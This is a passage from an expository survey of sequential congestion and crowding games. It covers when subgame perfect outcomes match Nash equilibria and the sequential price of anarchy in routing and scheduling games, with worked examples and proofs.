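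If player 1 takes {1,4} instead, choosing {2,3,4} would make player 2 the second user of resource 4, and player 2 would lose more than 5. So player 2 takes {2}, player 3 takes {3}, and player 1 is the only user of resource 1, with a payoff of 10 − 1 = 9. The table gives the best replies to each opening move.

| Player 1 takes | Player 2 replies | Player 3 replies | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
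| {1} | {2,3,4} | {1} | 0, 4, 0 |
| {1,4} | {2} | {3} | 9, 3, 2 |
| {2} | {1} | {3} | 3, 10, 2 |
| {3} | {1} | {2} | 2, 10, 3 |
| {2,3,4} | {1} | {1} | 4, 0, 0 |

So player 1 takes {1,4}. The outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 could drop resource 4 and get 10 if the others kept their choices. Every reply in the table is strictly better than the alternatives, so the result does not depend on ties, and the game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium for this order.

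The simultaneous game has an equilibrium in which players 1, 2 and 3 take {1}, {2} and {3}, with payoffs 10, 3 and 2. Player 2 would not gain by switching to {2,3,4} because player 3 is using resource 3. When the players move in turn, player 2 chooses before player 3, so player 1 has to keep player 2 from taking {2,3,4}, which lowers player 1's payoff by 1.

That equilibrium is also strong, but no order of moves produces it. All three players have the same strategy sets and payoffs, so a new order only changes which player ends up with which strategy. Theorem 2 therefore fails in this game along with Theorem 1.

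The proof of Theorem 1 fails here because player 1 keeps a resource when switching. In a crowding game, a player who switches gives up the old option altogether, and the lemma limits how crowded the new one can become. Here player 1 would switch from {1,4} to {1} and keep resource 1. In the test, player 1 remains the only user of resource 1, but after the later players react it has two users.

Player 1's choice is strictly dominated, meaning that some other option is better against every combination of the other players' choices. De Jong and Uetz (2014), in *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Atomic Congestion Games*, also constructed games in which a player chooses a strictly dominated option in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Deleting dominated options first can therefore change the solution of a sequential game, although it is safe when looking for equilibria of the simultaneous game.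 In Milchtaich's game, for example, deleting {1,4} would make {2,3,4} player 1's best opening, and backward induction would give player 1 a payoff of 4 instead of 9.

### Two drivers on a network

The outcome can also fail to be a Nash equilibrium with only two players. In an example from Correa and colleagues, two drivers travel from $s$ to $t$, and each road's cost to a driver is a fixed number multiplied by its number of users.

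| Road | Cost per user on the road |
|---|---|
| $s$ to $t$, direct | 4 |
| $s$ to $u$, cheap | 1 |
| $s$ to $u$, dear | 2 |
| $u$ to $v$ | 1 |
| $u$ to $w$ | 0 |
| $v$ to $w$ | 0 |
| $v$ to $t$ | 0 |
| $w$ to $t$ | 1 |

From $u$, a driver can reach $t$ through $v$ or through $w$, and either route costs 1 if no one else uses it. A third route, $u$–$v$–$w$–$t$, uses both roads that have a cost, so it seems pointless.

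Suppose driver 1, who moves first, takes the cheap road and then $u$–$v$–$t$. Driver 2 can also take the cheap road and go through $w$, which costs 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. Sharing the cheap road raises driver 1's cost from 2 to 3.

Suppose driver 1 takes the cheap road and then the long way, $u$–$v$–$w$–$t$, which costs 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. Driver 2 would share a road with driver 1 on either way out of $u$, and no route costs driver 2 less than 4. Driver 2 may then take the direct road, which costs 4. The total cost is 7 where 5 is possible, a ratio of 7/5.

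This outcome is subgame perfect but not a Nash equilibrium. If driver 2 stayed on the direct road, driver 1 could reduce its cost from 3 to 2 by going straight from $v$ to $t$. Driver 1 doesn't do so in the sequential game because driver 2 would then take the cheap road, and driver 1's cost would still be 3.

As it stands, the example needs ties to break in a particular way. When driver 1 takes the long way, the direct road and four other routes all cost driver 2 the same. When driver 1 takes $u$–$v$–$t$, driver 2 is indifferent between sharing the cheap road and taking the dear one. Small changes to the costs remove this objection. Add 0.01 per user to the dear road and to the roads from $u$ to $w$ and from $v$ to $t$, and leave the others alone. (The published version also adds the same amount to the direct road, but that road would then still tie with two of the other routes.)

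| Driver 1's route | Driver 2's best reply | Cost to driver 1 | Cost to driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, $u$–$v$–$t$ | cheap, $u$–$w$–$t$ | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| cheap, $u$–$w$–$t$ | cheap, $u$–$v$–$t$ | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| cheap, $u$–$v$–$w$–$t$ | direct | 3 | 4 |
| dear, $u$–$v$–$t$ | cheap, $u$–$w$–$t$ | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| dear, $u$–$w$–$t$ | cheap, $u$–$v$–$t$ | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| dear, $u$–$v$–$w$–$t$ | cheap, $u$–$v$–$t$ or $u$–$w$–$t$ | 5.01 | 3.01 |
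| direct | cheap, $u$–$v$–$t$ or $u$–$w$–$t$ | 4 | 2.01 |

Driver 1 now strictly prefers the long way, and driver 2 then strictly prefers the direct road. The outcome with costs 3 and 4 is the only subgame perfect one, and driver 1 could still save 0.99 by switching alone to $u$–$v$–$t$. Driver 2 is still indifferent between routes only after two of driver 1's possible choices, both of which cost driver 1 at least 4. Much smaller changes to all eight costs would remove these ties too, without affecting the outcome.

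When players choose sets of resources, the absence of ties guarantees that a subgame perfect outcome is a Nash equilibrium only if the sets also have a suitable structure. Correa and colleagues remark that the mismatch between the two seems avoidable in games without ties, but their own altered network is a counterexample.

### Networks on which the two agree

The simplest safe case is a set of parallel links, where each player takes one road and all players can choose from the same roads at the same costs. De Jong and Uetz prove that if each road's cost is a fixed charge plus an amount proportional to its number of users, every subgame perfect outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This holds even with ties, so it goes further than Theorem 1.

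The proof starts from a player who would rather be on another road at the end of the game. If that player had taken the other road, some later player would have had the same kind of regret. The same argument applies to the later player, but it must stop at the last mover, who sees all the other choices and so never has any regret.

Groenland and Schäfer extend the match to some networks in which routes share roads. All players travel between the same two points and face the same costs, which never fall with the number of users. The network must be extension-parallel, which means that it can be built by the following rules:

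- A single road is an extension-parallel network.
- Two extension-parallel networks placed side by side, with the same start and the same finish, form another.
- So do a single road and an extension-parallel network placed one after the other.

For example, the network of the bike and the metro from the section on ties can be built by putting a long path and a short path side by side, adding one road in front of them, and adding another road beside the whole. The rules do not allow two networks to be joined end to end if each offers a choice of routes. Without this restriction, they would produce the larger class of series-parallel networks.

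In an extension-parallel network, every route has a road that no other route uses, so finding a route without one is a quick way to rule a network out. In the two-driver network, the route that starts on the lower-cost road and continues $u$–$v$–$w$–$t$ has no such road. Its road from $v$ to $w$ is the only one that the shorter routes avoid, and a driver who starts on the higher-cost road can use it too.

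For a game without ties on an extension-parallel network, Groenland and Schäfer prove that the subgame perfect outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. They first show that every equilibrium has the same number of players on each route, and that greedy choice produces such an equilibrium. They then complete the proof by induction on the number of players.

Suppose that player 1 opens with a route $X$ and the others then reach an equilibrium among themselves. If the full outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, only player 1 can want to switch, say to the best available route $P$. On these networks, a lemma of Fotakis shows that the others still have no reason to switch after player 1 does. The new outcome is therefore an equilibrium, so $P$ is one of the routes in the unique equilibrium pattern. But player 1 could have opened with $P$, and the others would then have filled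 the remaining places in that pattern. Player 1 would have been better off than with $X$, so $X$ was not a subgame perfect choice.

By the same argument, the first mover takes the lowest-cost route in the pattern, the next mover takes the lowest-cost route left, and so on. With ties, every equilibrium of the simultaneous game is still a subgame perfect outcome, but a subgame perfect outcome may not be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, as in the bike and metro example.

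The exact correspondence between subgame perfect outcomes and Nash equilibria can fail outside extension-parallel networks. Groenland and Schäfer give an example in which three players each choose road $r$ or $s$ and then road $t$ or $u$. The costs create no ties, but the subgame perfect outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

| Road | One user | Two users | Three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1 | 3 | 100 |
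| $s$ | 2 | 4 | 200 |
| $t$ | 1.1 | 4.1 | 100.1 |
| $u$ | 2.2 | 3.2 | 100.2 |

Greedy choice leads to the routes $rt$, $su$ and $ru$, with costs 4.1, 5.2 and 6.2. Backward induction leads to $st$, $ru$ and $ru$, with costs 3.1, 6.2 and 6.2. Each road has the same number of users in both outcomes, and both are equilibria of the simultaneous game. Looking ahead lets the first mover combine the two roads that will have only one user. Backward induction does not lead to the greedy equilibrium in any order of play. It can therefore fail to reach some equilibria on such a network, which is a milder failure than in the example with two drivers.

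### Players who count for more than one

If a lorry takes up the space of two cars, the number of users no longer determines the payoffs. In weighted congestion games, payoffs depend instead on the load on each resource, which is the total weight of its users.

The test always fails when the simultaneous game has no pure equilibrium. The game with weights 1, 2 and 3 from Milchtaich's 1996 paper is an example. Each of its six sequential versions still has a subgame perfect equilibrium, but its outcome fails the test.

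According to *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, a pure equilibrium always exists when each resource's cost is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its load. With other costs that never fall as load rises, one may not exist, even for two players with the same options. Sequential play need not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. In the network above, for example, a pure equilibrium exists because the two drivers have equal weight and costs are proportional to load.

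### When players like company

Step 4 in the proof of Theorem 1 requires players who dislike crowding. Milchtaich describes a game with three players and three options in which sharing an option is better than being alone. Player $i$'s home is option $i$. Each player can also visit a second option, which is option 2 for player 1, option 3 for player 2 and option 1 for player 3. The following payoffs fit his inequalities, and a player's remaining option always gives −1.

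| | Alone | With one other | With both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Visiting | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The third option is never worth choosing, so the only person a visitor can meet is the one who lives there. Visiting gives a payoff of 4 if that player is at home and 1 if not, while staying at home gives 2 or 3. Each player therefore wants to visit exactly when the next player stays at home. In a pure-strategy equilibrium of the simultaneous game, each player would have to do the opposite of the next player around the circle. This is impossible with three players, so no such equilibrium exists.

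Now the players move in the order 1, 2, 3. If player 1 stays at home, player 3 will visit player 1, so player 2 has nobody to visit and stays at home. Player 1 then gets 3. If player 1 goes to option 2, player 3 will stay at home, so player 2 will go to option 3 to join player 3, leaving player 1 alone with a payoff of 1. Player 1 therefore stays at home, player 2 does the same, and player 3 visits player 1, giving payoffs of 3, 2 and 4. Switching to option 2 would raise player 1's payoff to 4, but only if player 2 were sure to stay there.

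The outcome of this game is not a Nash equilibrium because players both benefit from sharing a resource and differ in which resources they prefer. Groenland and Schäfer study cost-sharing games, in which a resource's cost is the same for all its users and never rises with their number. If each player picks a single resource and there are no ties, every subgame perfect outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, even if some resources are unavailable to some players.

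When a resource costs each user less as more players share it, the players' interests align, and the sequential outcome is a Nash equilibrium if there are no ties. Consider the resource that would have the lowest cost if everyone who may use it did so. No other choice can cost those players less, so they all choose it, whatever the order of moves. The same argument then applies to the remaining players and resources. If all players have the same options, the result also holds when the options are sets of resources, and everyone picks the set with the lowest cost when all $n$ players use it. With ties, the outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium, even for two identical resources.

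### Crowd-avoiders and crowd-seekers

Milchtaich and Zalkind study $n$ players who each pick one of $m$ identical resources. Avoiders want as few people as possible on their resource, and the $n_s$ seekers want as many as possible. There is at least one player of each kind. With one of each and two resources, the simultaneous game has no equilibrium, because the seeker wants to switch whenever they are apart and the avoider wants to switch whenever they are together.

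In general, it has one if and only if

$$\frac{n-1}{m} < n_s - 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{n-1}{m} \text{ is an integer.}$$

In any equilibrium, all the seekers must be on the same resource, and it must have more users than any other, or some seeker would move. The first condition is that there are enough seekers to form the largest group by themselves while the avoiders spread out evenly over the other resources.

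Otherwise some avoiders must share the seekers' resource to make it the largest. They will stay there only if each of the other resources has exactly one user fewer, because an avoider who moves adds one user to the new resource. The total number of players is then one more than a multiple of $m$, which is the second condition. For example, with two seekers and three resources, an equilibrium exists when there are 3, 4, 7 or 10 players but not when there are 5, 6, 8 or 9.

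Even when an equilibrium exists, sequential play may not lead to one. Milchtaich and Zalkind give an example with one avoider, two seekers and two resources. In equilibrium, the seekers share one resource and the avoider has the other. If the avoider moves first, the next player, a seeker, joins the avoider, knowing that the last player will then join them. All three end up together, which is the worst result for the avoider and the best for the seekers.

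The avoider would gain by switching to the empty resource while the others stayed where they were, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the sequential game, choosing that resource first would not have helped the avoider, because the seekers would have followed. For this order of moves, no subgame perfect equilibrium gives a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

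A suitable order of moves can make the outcome a Nash equilibrium. Milchtaich and Zalkind prove that every equilibrium of the simultaneous game is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium in which all the seekers move before the avoiders. There, each player takes the resource that looks best given the earlier choices, and ties go to the resource that comes first in a fixed list. But if avoiders who broke this rule are on any of the tied resources, the next player joins the one who broke it most recently. This punishment is credible because it does not make the punisher worse off, and it is enough to make the avoiders follow the rule.

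The theorem guarantees one subgame perfect equilibrium whose outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but ties may allow others whose outcomes are not. In the three-player game where the two seekers move first, the second seeker may take the empty resource if the avoider, who is then indifferent between the two resources, would join the second seeker there. The first seeker is left alone and would prefer to move to the other resource, so the outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

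With at least two seekers, none of the equilibria in these games is strong, because the seekers could all gain by switching together to the resource with the most avoiders. Each equilibrium is still the outcome of some order of play, although Theorem 2 guarantees this only for the strong equilibria of crowding games.

### A checklist for another game

1. **Do later players affect earlier ones?** Correa and colleagues mention traffic models in which a driver delays only the drivers behind. Greedy choice is then optimal, and the outcome passes the test, because nothing that happens later can change what a player gets. If payoffs depend on the final numbers, continue.
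2. **Does each player add one to the count?** If the players have different weights, or care about who the others are, check first that the simultaneous game has a pure equilibrium at all.
3. **Can anybody gain from company?** If so, Theorem 1 does not apply. The match still holds in cost-sharing games without ties if the costs are the same for all users and each player picks one resource, or if all players have the same sets.
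4. **Does each player pick a single option?** If crowding is never welcome, Theorem 1 applies. If players pick sets, look for a common start and finish, costs shared by all, an extension-parallel network and no ties.
5. **Are there ties?** In a crowding game, one subgame perfect outcome for each order is sure to pass, but others may fail. On parallel links with a fixed charge and a proportional cost, all of them pass.

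When these questions give no guarantee, we can solve the game with every option included, even dominated ones, and test the outcome directly. The last mover needs no check because that player has already chosen the best reply to the others' actual choices. For each other player, we add one user to each resource the player would newly take up by switching, and leave the count unchanged on any resource the player would keep.

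## Measuring what sequential choice costs or saves the group

An outcome can pass the test of the simultaneous game and still be poor for the players as a group. To measure this, most papers add up the players' costs, where a cost is a payoff with its sign reversed, and write $C(A)$ for the total in outcome $A$. If $O$ is the outcome with the lowest total cost, the two standard ratios are

$$\text{PoA} = \max_{A \,\in\, \text{NE}} \frac{C(A)}{C(O)}, \qquad \text{SPoA} = \max_{A \,\in\, \text{SPE}} \frac{C(A)}{C(O)}.$$

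In the price of anarchy (PoA), $A$ ranges over the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. In the sequential price of anarchy (SPoA), it ranges over the outcomes of all subgame perfect equilibria for all orders of moves. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the PoA in 1999, and Paes Leme and colleagues introduced the SPoA in 2012. Each ratio is 1 when the worst equilibrium is as good as possible for the group. For a class of games, the ratio is the highest value that games in the class reach or approach.

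### A game in which taking turns helps

Two players use three roads, X, Y and Z. Each player's delay on a road is the number of players using it, multiplied by 2 on X, 1 on Y and 3 on Z. Player 1 needs either X or Y. Player 2 needs either X or both Y and Z. This is a worst-case network from *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players*, with equal weights and without the roads that have no delay.

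| Player 1 | Player 2 | Cost to 1 | Cost to 2 | Total | Equilibrium of the simultaneous game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | X | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| X | Y and Z | 2 | 4 | 6 | yes |
| Y | Y and Z | 2 | 5 | 7 | no |
| X | X | 4 | 4 | 8 | no |

In the second row, each player uses the road that would suit the other. Player 1's cost would also be 2 on Y, because player 2 is there, and player 2's cost would be 4 on X. Neither gains by switching alone, so the price of anarchy is 6/3 = 2.

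Suppose player 1 chooses first. If player 1 takes Y, player 2 takes X and player 1's cost is 1. If player 1 takes X, player 1's cost is at least 2. So player 1 takes Y, and the total cost is 3. If player 2 chooses first, player 2's cost is 2 on X and at least 4 on the other route, so the outcome is the same. The sequential price of anarchy is therefore 1.

Adding the same constant to the cost of every route changes these ratios but not the equilibria. If each player also had to pay a fixed toll of 10, every comparison between routes would stay the same, but the totals would be 23 and 26 and the price of anarchy would fall to about 1.13.

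In a generic crowding game, every subgame perfect outcome is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the sequential price of anarchy is at most the price of anarchy. Some order of moves also leads to the equilibrium with the lowest total cost. That equilibrium is strong, because any equilibrium that Pareto dominated it would have a lower total cost, and Theorem 2 therefore gives such an order.

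### Jobs that choose machines

Paes Leme and colleagues make the case for sequential play using games with a very high price of anarchy. They argue that the bad equilibria in these games need an unnatural kind of coordination, which disappears when players move one at a time.

In the scheduling game, each player has a job and picks a machine for it. The machines are "unrelated", meaning that a job's running time may depend on the machine in any way, so one machine can be fast for some jobs and slow for others. Each player wants a low load on the chosen machine, where the load is the total running time of all jobs on it. The group's cost is the makespan, the highest load on any machine, rather than the sum of the players' costs.

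Suppose job 1 takes 1 hour on machine 1 and 100 hours on machine 2, and job 2 the reverse. If each job is on its slow machine, both loads are 100, and a job that moved alone would face a load of 101. This is an equilibrium, although the best makespan is 1. Replacing 100 with larger numbers makes the price of anarchy as large as we like. As with the two players who each hold the other's favourite option, taking turns solves the problem. The first job takes its fast machine, the second job takes the other machine, which is its own fast one, and the makespan is 1.

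With $n$ jobs and $m$ machines, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the sequential price of anarchy is at most of order $m \cdot 2^n$, however extreme the running times are. Let $t_j$ be the shortest time that job $j$ needs on any machine. They show by induction that if the highest load is $L$ when job $k$ chooses, the final makespan is at most

$$L + 2^{\,n-k}(t_k + t_{k+1} + \dots + t_n).$$

For the last job this is clear, since its fastest machine gives a load of at most $L + t_n$. An earlier job $k$ could also take its fastest machine, and the highest load would then be at most $L + t_k$. By the induction hypothesis, its final cost would be at most

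$$B = L + t_k + 2^{\,n-k-1}(t_{k+1} + \dots + t_n).$$

Job $k$ ends up on a machine with load at most $B$, so no machine has a load above $B$ right after its move. The later jobs then add at most $2^{\,n-k-1}(t_{k+1} + \dots + t_n)$, which gives the bound. At the start $L$ is zero, and the sum of all the $t_j$ is at most $m$ times the best makespan, because even the best schedule must fit that much work onto $m$ machines.

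A bound that doubles with every job is weak reassurance, and the true ratio can indeed be large. Hassin and Yovel (2014), in *Sequential Scheduling on Identical Machines*, give an example with three jobs and two unrelated machines. With particular numbers it looks like this:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on machine 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Time on machine 2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

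The best schedule puts jobs 1 and 2 on machine 1 and job 3 on machine 2, with a makespan of 1.2. Job 1 needs only 0.2 on machine 1. But if it chose that machine, job 2 would choose machine 2 to finish at 1.1 instead of 1.2, and job 3 would then join job 1, bringing the load on machine 1 to 2.1. If job 1 chooses machine 2 instead, jobs 2 and 3 both choose machine 1, and job 1 finishes at 1.9. So job 1 chooses machine 2, although it runs more than nine times as long there, and the makespan is 2.9. As job 1's time on machine 1 shrinks and the other times change to match, the ratio of this makespan to the best one approaches 3.

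Hassin and Yovel conjectured that the worst possible ratio for two unrelated machines is 3. Giessler and colleagues disproved this by constructing games in which the ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of jobs. According to *The curse of rationality in sequential scheduling games* (Chen and Xu, 2020), the ratio grows no faster than that on two machines, while greedy players never do worse than a ratio of 2. In the example, greedy choice gives a makespan of 2.1 instead of 2.9, so the foresight that removes the 100-hour equilibrium can also make the outcome worse.

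Giessler and colleagues prove that an authority can always steer the jobs to an optimal schedule by choosing which job moves next based on the choices made so far, without otherwise influencing those choices.

### Identical machines

Hassin and Yovel's main results are for identical machines, meaning that a given job takes the same time on every machine. With $m$ such machines, the sequential price of anarchy is at most $2 - 1/m$. Correa and colleagues later describe these machines as "related", a term for machines that differ in speed.

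The proof uses the fact that jobs on the same machine face the same load. By an argument of Graham's, a job that joins the machine with the lowest current load faces, on arrival, a load of at most $2 - 1/m$ times the best makespan. The last job can therefore guarantee itself this bound. A later job won't push an earlier job's load above the bound, because it would face that load too and could have stayed within the bound elsewhere. The guarantee therefore extends back to the first mover.

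On two machines the bound is 3/2, and some games come arbitrarily close to it. Take jobs of length 1, 1.1 and 2, in that order. Job 1 takes one machine and job 2 the other, because job 3 will then join job 1. The makespan is 3, against 2.1 if the two short jobs shared a machine. If job 2 had length 0.9 and took the second machine, job 3 would join it there. Job 2 would therefore share with job 1 instead, and the makespan would be 2, the best possible. Job 2 is better off with length 1.1 than 0.9, because the load on its machine is 1.1 rather than 1.9.

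Here the worst case is worse under sequential play than under simultaneous play in pure strategies. Take an equilibrium of the simultaneous game on two identical machines, with loads $L_1 \ge L_2$. If the busier machine has a single job, the schedule is optimal. Otherwise its shortest job has length at most $L_1/2$ and wouldn't finish earlier by moving, so $L_1 \le L_2 + L_1/2$. Then $L_2$ is at least $L_1/2$, the total work is at least $\tfrac{3}{2}L_1$, and no schedule has a makespan below $\tfrac{3}{4}L_1$. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4/3. The sequential outcome for the jobs of length 1, 1.1 and 2 can exceed this bound because it isn't an equilibrium of the simultaneous game: job 1 would finish earlier by moving once job 3 has settled. Theorem 1 doesn't apply because the jobs have different lengths, so this isn't a crowding game.

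Letting the longest jobs choose first lowers the sequential bound to $4/3 - 1/(3m)$, or 7/6 on two machines.

### Roads whose cost rises in a straight line

Most exact values are for Rosenthal's games with affine costs, where a resource with $x$ users costs each of them $\alpha + \beta x$, with $\alpha, \beta \ge 0$. The measure is again the total cost. A game is symmetric if all players can choose from the same sets of resources.

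| Players and game | Price of anarchy | Sequential price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, any sets | 2 | 3/2 |
| 3, any sets | 5/2 | 1039/488 ≈ 2.13 |
| 4, any sets | 5/2 | about 2.65 |
| 2, symmetric | 8/5 | 7/5 |
| $n$, symmetric network | $(5n-2)/(2n+1)$ | at least a multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ |

De Jong and Uetz (2019), in *The Sequential Price of Anarchy for Affine Congestion Games with Few Players*, settle the first two rows. Their two-player example has three resources, A, B and C, whose cost to each user is 1, 1 and 2 times the number of users. Player 1 chooses A or B, then player 2 chooses B or C. The total cost is lowest, at 2, when player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B. But player 1's cost is also 1 on B if player 2 responds by taking C, which player 2 may do because C and sharing B both cost 2. The total is then 3. Changing the multipliers to 1, 0.99 and 1.97 removes the ties. Player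 1 then strictly prefers B, player 2 strictly prefers C in response, and the total is still 1.49 times the lowest possible.

In any game with two players, the total cost of the subgame perfect outcome is at most 3/2 times that of the best outcome. The full proof is short. Let $(O_1, O_2)$ be the best outcome and $(E_1, E_2)$ the subgame perfect one, and let $R$ be player 2's planned reply to $O_1$. Write $v(S)$ for the cost of a set $S$ to a player who uses it alone, and $w(S,T)$ for the extra cost that each player bears on the resources that $S$ and $T$ share. Because costs are affine, $w(S,T)$ is at most $v(S)$ and at most $v(T)$. Let $s = w(O_1,R)$.

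1. Player 1 could have chosen $O_1$, so $C_1(E) \le v(O_1) + s$.
2. Player 2 prefers $R$ to $O_2$ after $O_1$, so $v(R) + s \le C_2(O)$.
3. Player 2 could have answered $E_1$ with $R$, so $C_2(E) \le v(R) + w(E_1,R)$. The last term is at most $v(R)$, which gives $C_2(E) \le 2C_2(O) - 2s$.
4. The same term is also at most $C_1(E)$, which gives $C_2(E) \le C_2(O) + v(O_1)$.

Add twice the first inequality to the results of steps 3 and 4. The terms in $s$ cancel, leaving

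$$2\,C(E) \le 3\,v(O_1) + 3\,C_2(O) \le 3\,C(O).$$

De Jong and Uetz used a computer to find the worst three-player game. Player 1 needs only two options, the one in the best outcome and the one in the equilibrium. Player 2 needs three, the best-outcome option and a reply to each of player 1's options. Player 3 needs $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$, a reply to each combination of the earlier players' options plus the best-outcome option. That makes 12 options in total. Two resources that belong to the same options can be merged into one, so at most $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ resources matter. De Jong and Uetz then used a linear program to find the resource costs that make the ratio as large as possible. The worst game has a total cost of 1,039 in equilibrium and 488 in the best outcome.

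A fourth player needs 43 options, and the number of possible resources rises to $2^{55}-1$, far too many to list. Kolev (2016), in *Sequential price of anarchy for atomic congestion games*, searched smaller versions of the program for four to six players, and de Jong and Uetz cite this work for a four-player ratio above 2.55. Van den Bosse (2021), in *Computing the Sequential Price of Anarchy of Affine Congestion Games*, found the exact value for four players, about 2.65, by column generation, which adds variables to the program only when they can improve the result. The price of anarchy is 5/2 for any number of players, so taking turns improves the worst case with two or three players and worsens it with four or more, contrary to a conjecture de Jong and Uetz made in 2014.

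The ratio of 7/5 for two players in a symmetric network comes from the example of the two drivers, where the first takes an otherwise pointless detour to keep the second off a road, and their total cost is 7 instead of 5. Correa and colleagues prove that no symmetric affine game with two players has a higher ratio. That outcome can be the only subgame perfect one, so even the best subgame perfect equilibrium can have a total cost of nearly 7/5 of the minimum.

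When costs are affine and each player picks one road from the same list, the price of anarchy is 4/3. Every subgame perfect outcome of the sequential game is then also an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so the sequential price of anarchy is at most 4/3.

Players may also have different weights. If each player's cost is the delay multiplied by the player's own weight, *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* gives the sequential price of anarchy for weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ as

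$$1 + \frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2}.$$

With two players, the sequential price of anarchy is 3/2 for equal weights and about 1.10 when one player weighs ten times as much as the other. The corresponding values for simultaneous play are 2 and about 1.21, peaking at about 2.04 when one player is 27 per cent heavier. If players care only about the delay itself, the worst values are 2 for sequential play and about 2.155 for simultaneous play. Sequential play has the lower value for every pair of weights, but the difference vanishes as the weights become more unequal.

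### Threats that cost nothing to carry out

Paes Leme and colleagues called their paper *The Curse of Simultaneity*, while Correa and colleagues published an early version of theirs as *The curse of sequentiality in routing games*. Correa and colleagues prove that the sequential price of anarchy has no upper limit in symmetric networks, even though the price of anarchy there never exceeds 5/2.

Their network is a chain of $x$ segments, where $x$ is a square number. Each segment contains many parallel roads that cost $1/x$ per user, and zero-cost links that let a driver use several of these roads one after another, though one is enough. There are slightly more drivers than roads in a segment, so a few drivers have to share. In the best outcome, each driver takes one road per segment and nearly all have a total cost of $x \times 1/x = 1$.

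In the bad equilibrium, the drivers follow a master plan. With $x = 4$, a driver's cost on each road is 1/4 times the number of users. Except for a group at the end, the drivers travel in pairs. The first of each pair takes two unused roads in every segment, and the second takes the same two. Each of them uses eight roads with two users on each, for a total cost of 4 instead of 1.

If a driver departs from the plan, the next drivers punish the deviator, each joining them on a road, until at least one of the deviator's roads in every segment has four users. The remaining drivers spread out over the emptiest roads.

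| Driver's behaviour | Cost with $x = 4$ |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan | $8 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 4$ |
| Departs from it and meets punishment | at least $4 \times \tfrac{4}{4} = 4$ |
| Joins in punishing: one road with four users, three roads alone | $\tfrac{4}{4} + 3 \times \tfrac14 = 1.75$ |
| Refuses to punish | at least $4 \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 2$ |

The spare drivers at the end make the threat credible, as the last row shows. They outnumber the unused roads, so some of them must share a road with another driver. They choose the roads of whoever has deviated, and refusing to punish counts as deviating. A driver who refuses therefore shares a road in every segment and has a cost of 2, compared with 1.75 for punishing. For general $x$, the cost is $x$ for following the plan, $2 - 1/x$ for punishing and at least 2 for refusing.

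With 2,000 drivers in pairs, 80 spare drivers and 2,064 roads in each segment, the plan costs 8,112 in total, and the best outcome costs 2,112. Adding more pairs brings the ratio as close to 4 as we like, and longer chains can make it arbitrarily large. Correa and colleagues calculate that $6x^2$ drivers are enough for a ratio of at least $x/8$, so the sequential price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

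The sequential price of anarchy is at most $n$ when costs are affine. Each player could choose the same set of resources as in the best outcome, and even if all $n$ players used every resource in the set, the player's cost would be at most $n$ times what it is in the best outcome. Whether the growth is closer to $\sqrt{n}$ or to $n$ is open.

The construction relies on how drivers break ties. When no unused roads are left, a spare driver has the same cost on any road with one user, and chooses the deviator's road. If the spare drivers doubled up among themselves instead, a driver who refused to punish could travel alone at a cost of 1, so nobody would punish at a cost of 1.75 and the construction would fail. Another way of breaking the ties leads to the lowest possible total cost. Correa and colleagues concede that the construction may seem unrealistic. I think it is better evidence about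 the limits of what one can prove from subgame perfection alone than about traffic.

### What remains when ties are gone

The early results in favour of sequential play also depended on ties. Vittorio Bilò and colleagues re-examined the games of Paes Leme and colleagues in *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior* (2015), and Correa and colleagues summarise the findings.

| Game | Price of anarchy | Sequential, without ties | Sequential, with ties |
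|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a machine's fixed cost equally | $n$ | at most about $\ln n$ | proportional to $n$ |
| Consensus | unlimited | 1 | 3 |
| Scheduling on unrelated machines | unlimited | at most $2^n$ | between $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ and $2^n$, for some constant $c$ |

Suppose that $n$ players share costs, one machine costs 1.01 in total and another costs $n$, and everyone uses the expensive one. This is a bad equilibrium, because each player pays 1 and would pay 1.01 by switching alone. When players choose in turn without ties, the first can take the cheap machine and trust the others to follow. The cost-sharing row corrects the original paper, in which Paes Leme and colleagues stated that their logarithmic bound also holds with ties, because the result of Bilò and colleagues contradicts this.

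In consensus games with ties, sequential play still improves on simultaneous play, though by less than without ties. The sequential ratio is at most 3, while the price of anarchy has no upper limit. In cut games, where players want to be on the opposite side from their neighbours, sequential play doesn't lower the worst-case ratio. The price of anarchy is 2, Paes Leme and colleagues found a tie-free game with a sequential ratio of 2, and with ties the ratio reaches 3. The lower bound in the scheduling row requires the number of machines to grow with the number of jobs.

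*Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (2023) gives a more recent example of the harm done by ties. In these games, sellers choose which group of customers to attract and split any customers they both attract. Suppose that one location draws two customers and another draws one. If two sellers both go to the first location, each gets one customer, the same number as either would get by moving to the second. Together they serve two customers when they could have served three. The paper proves that the worst sequential ratio is 3/2 for two identical sellers and at least $2 - 1/n$ for $n > 2$ sellers.

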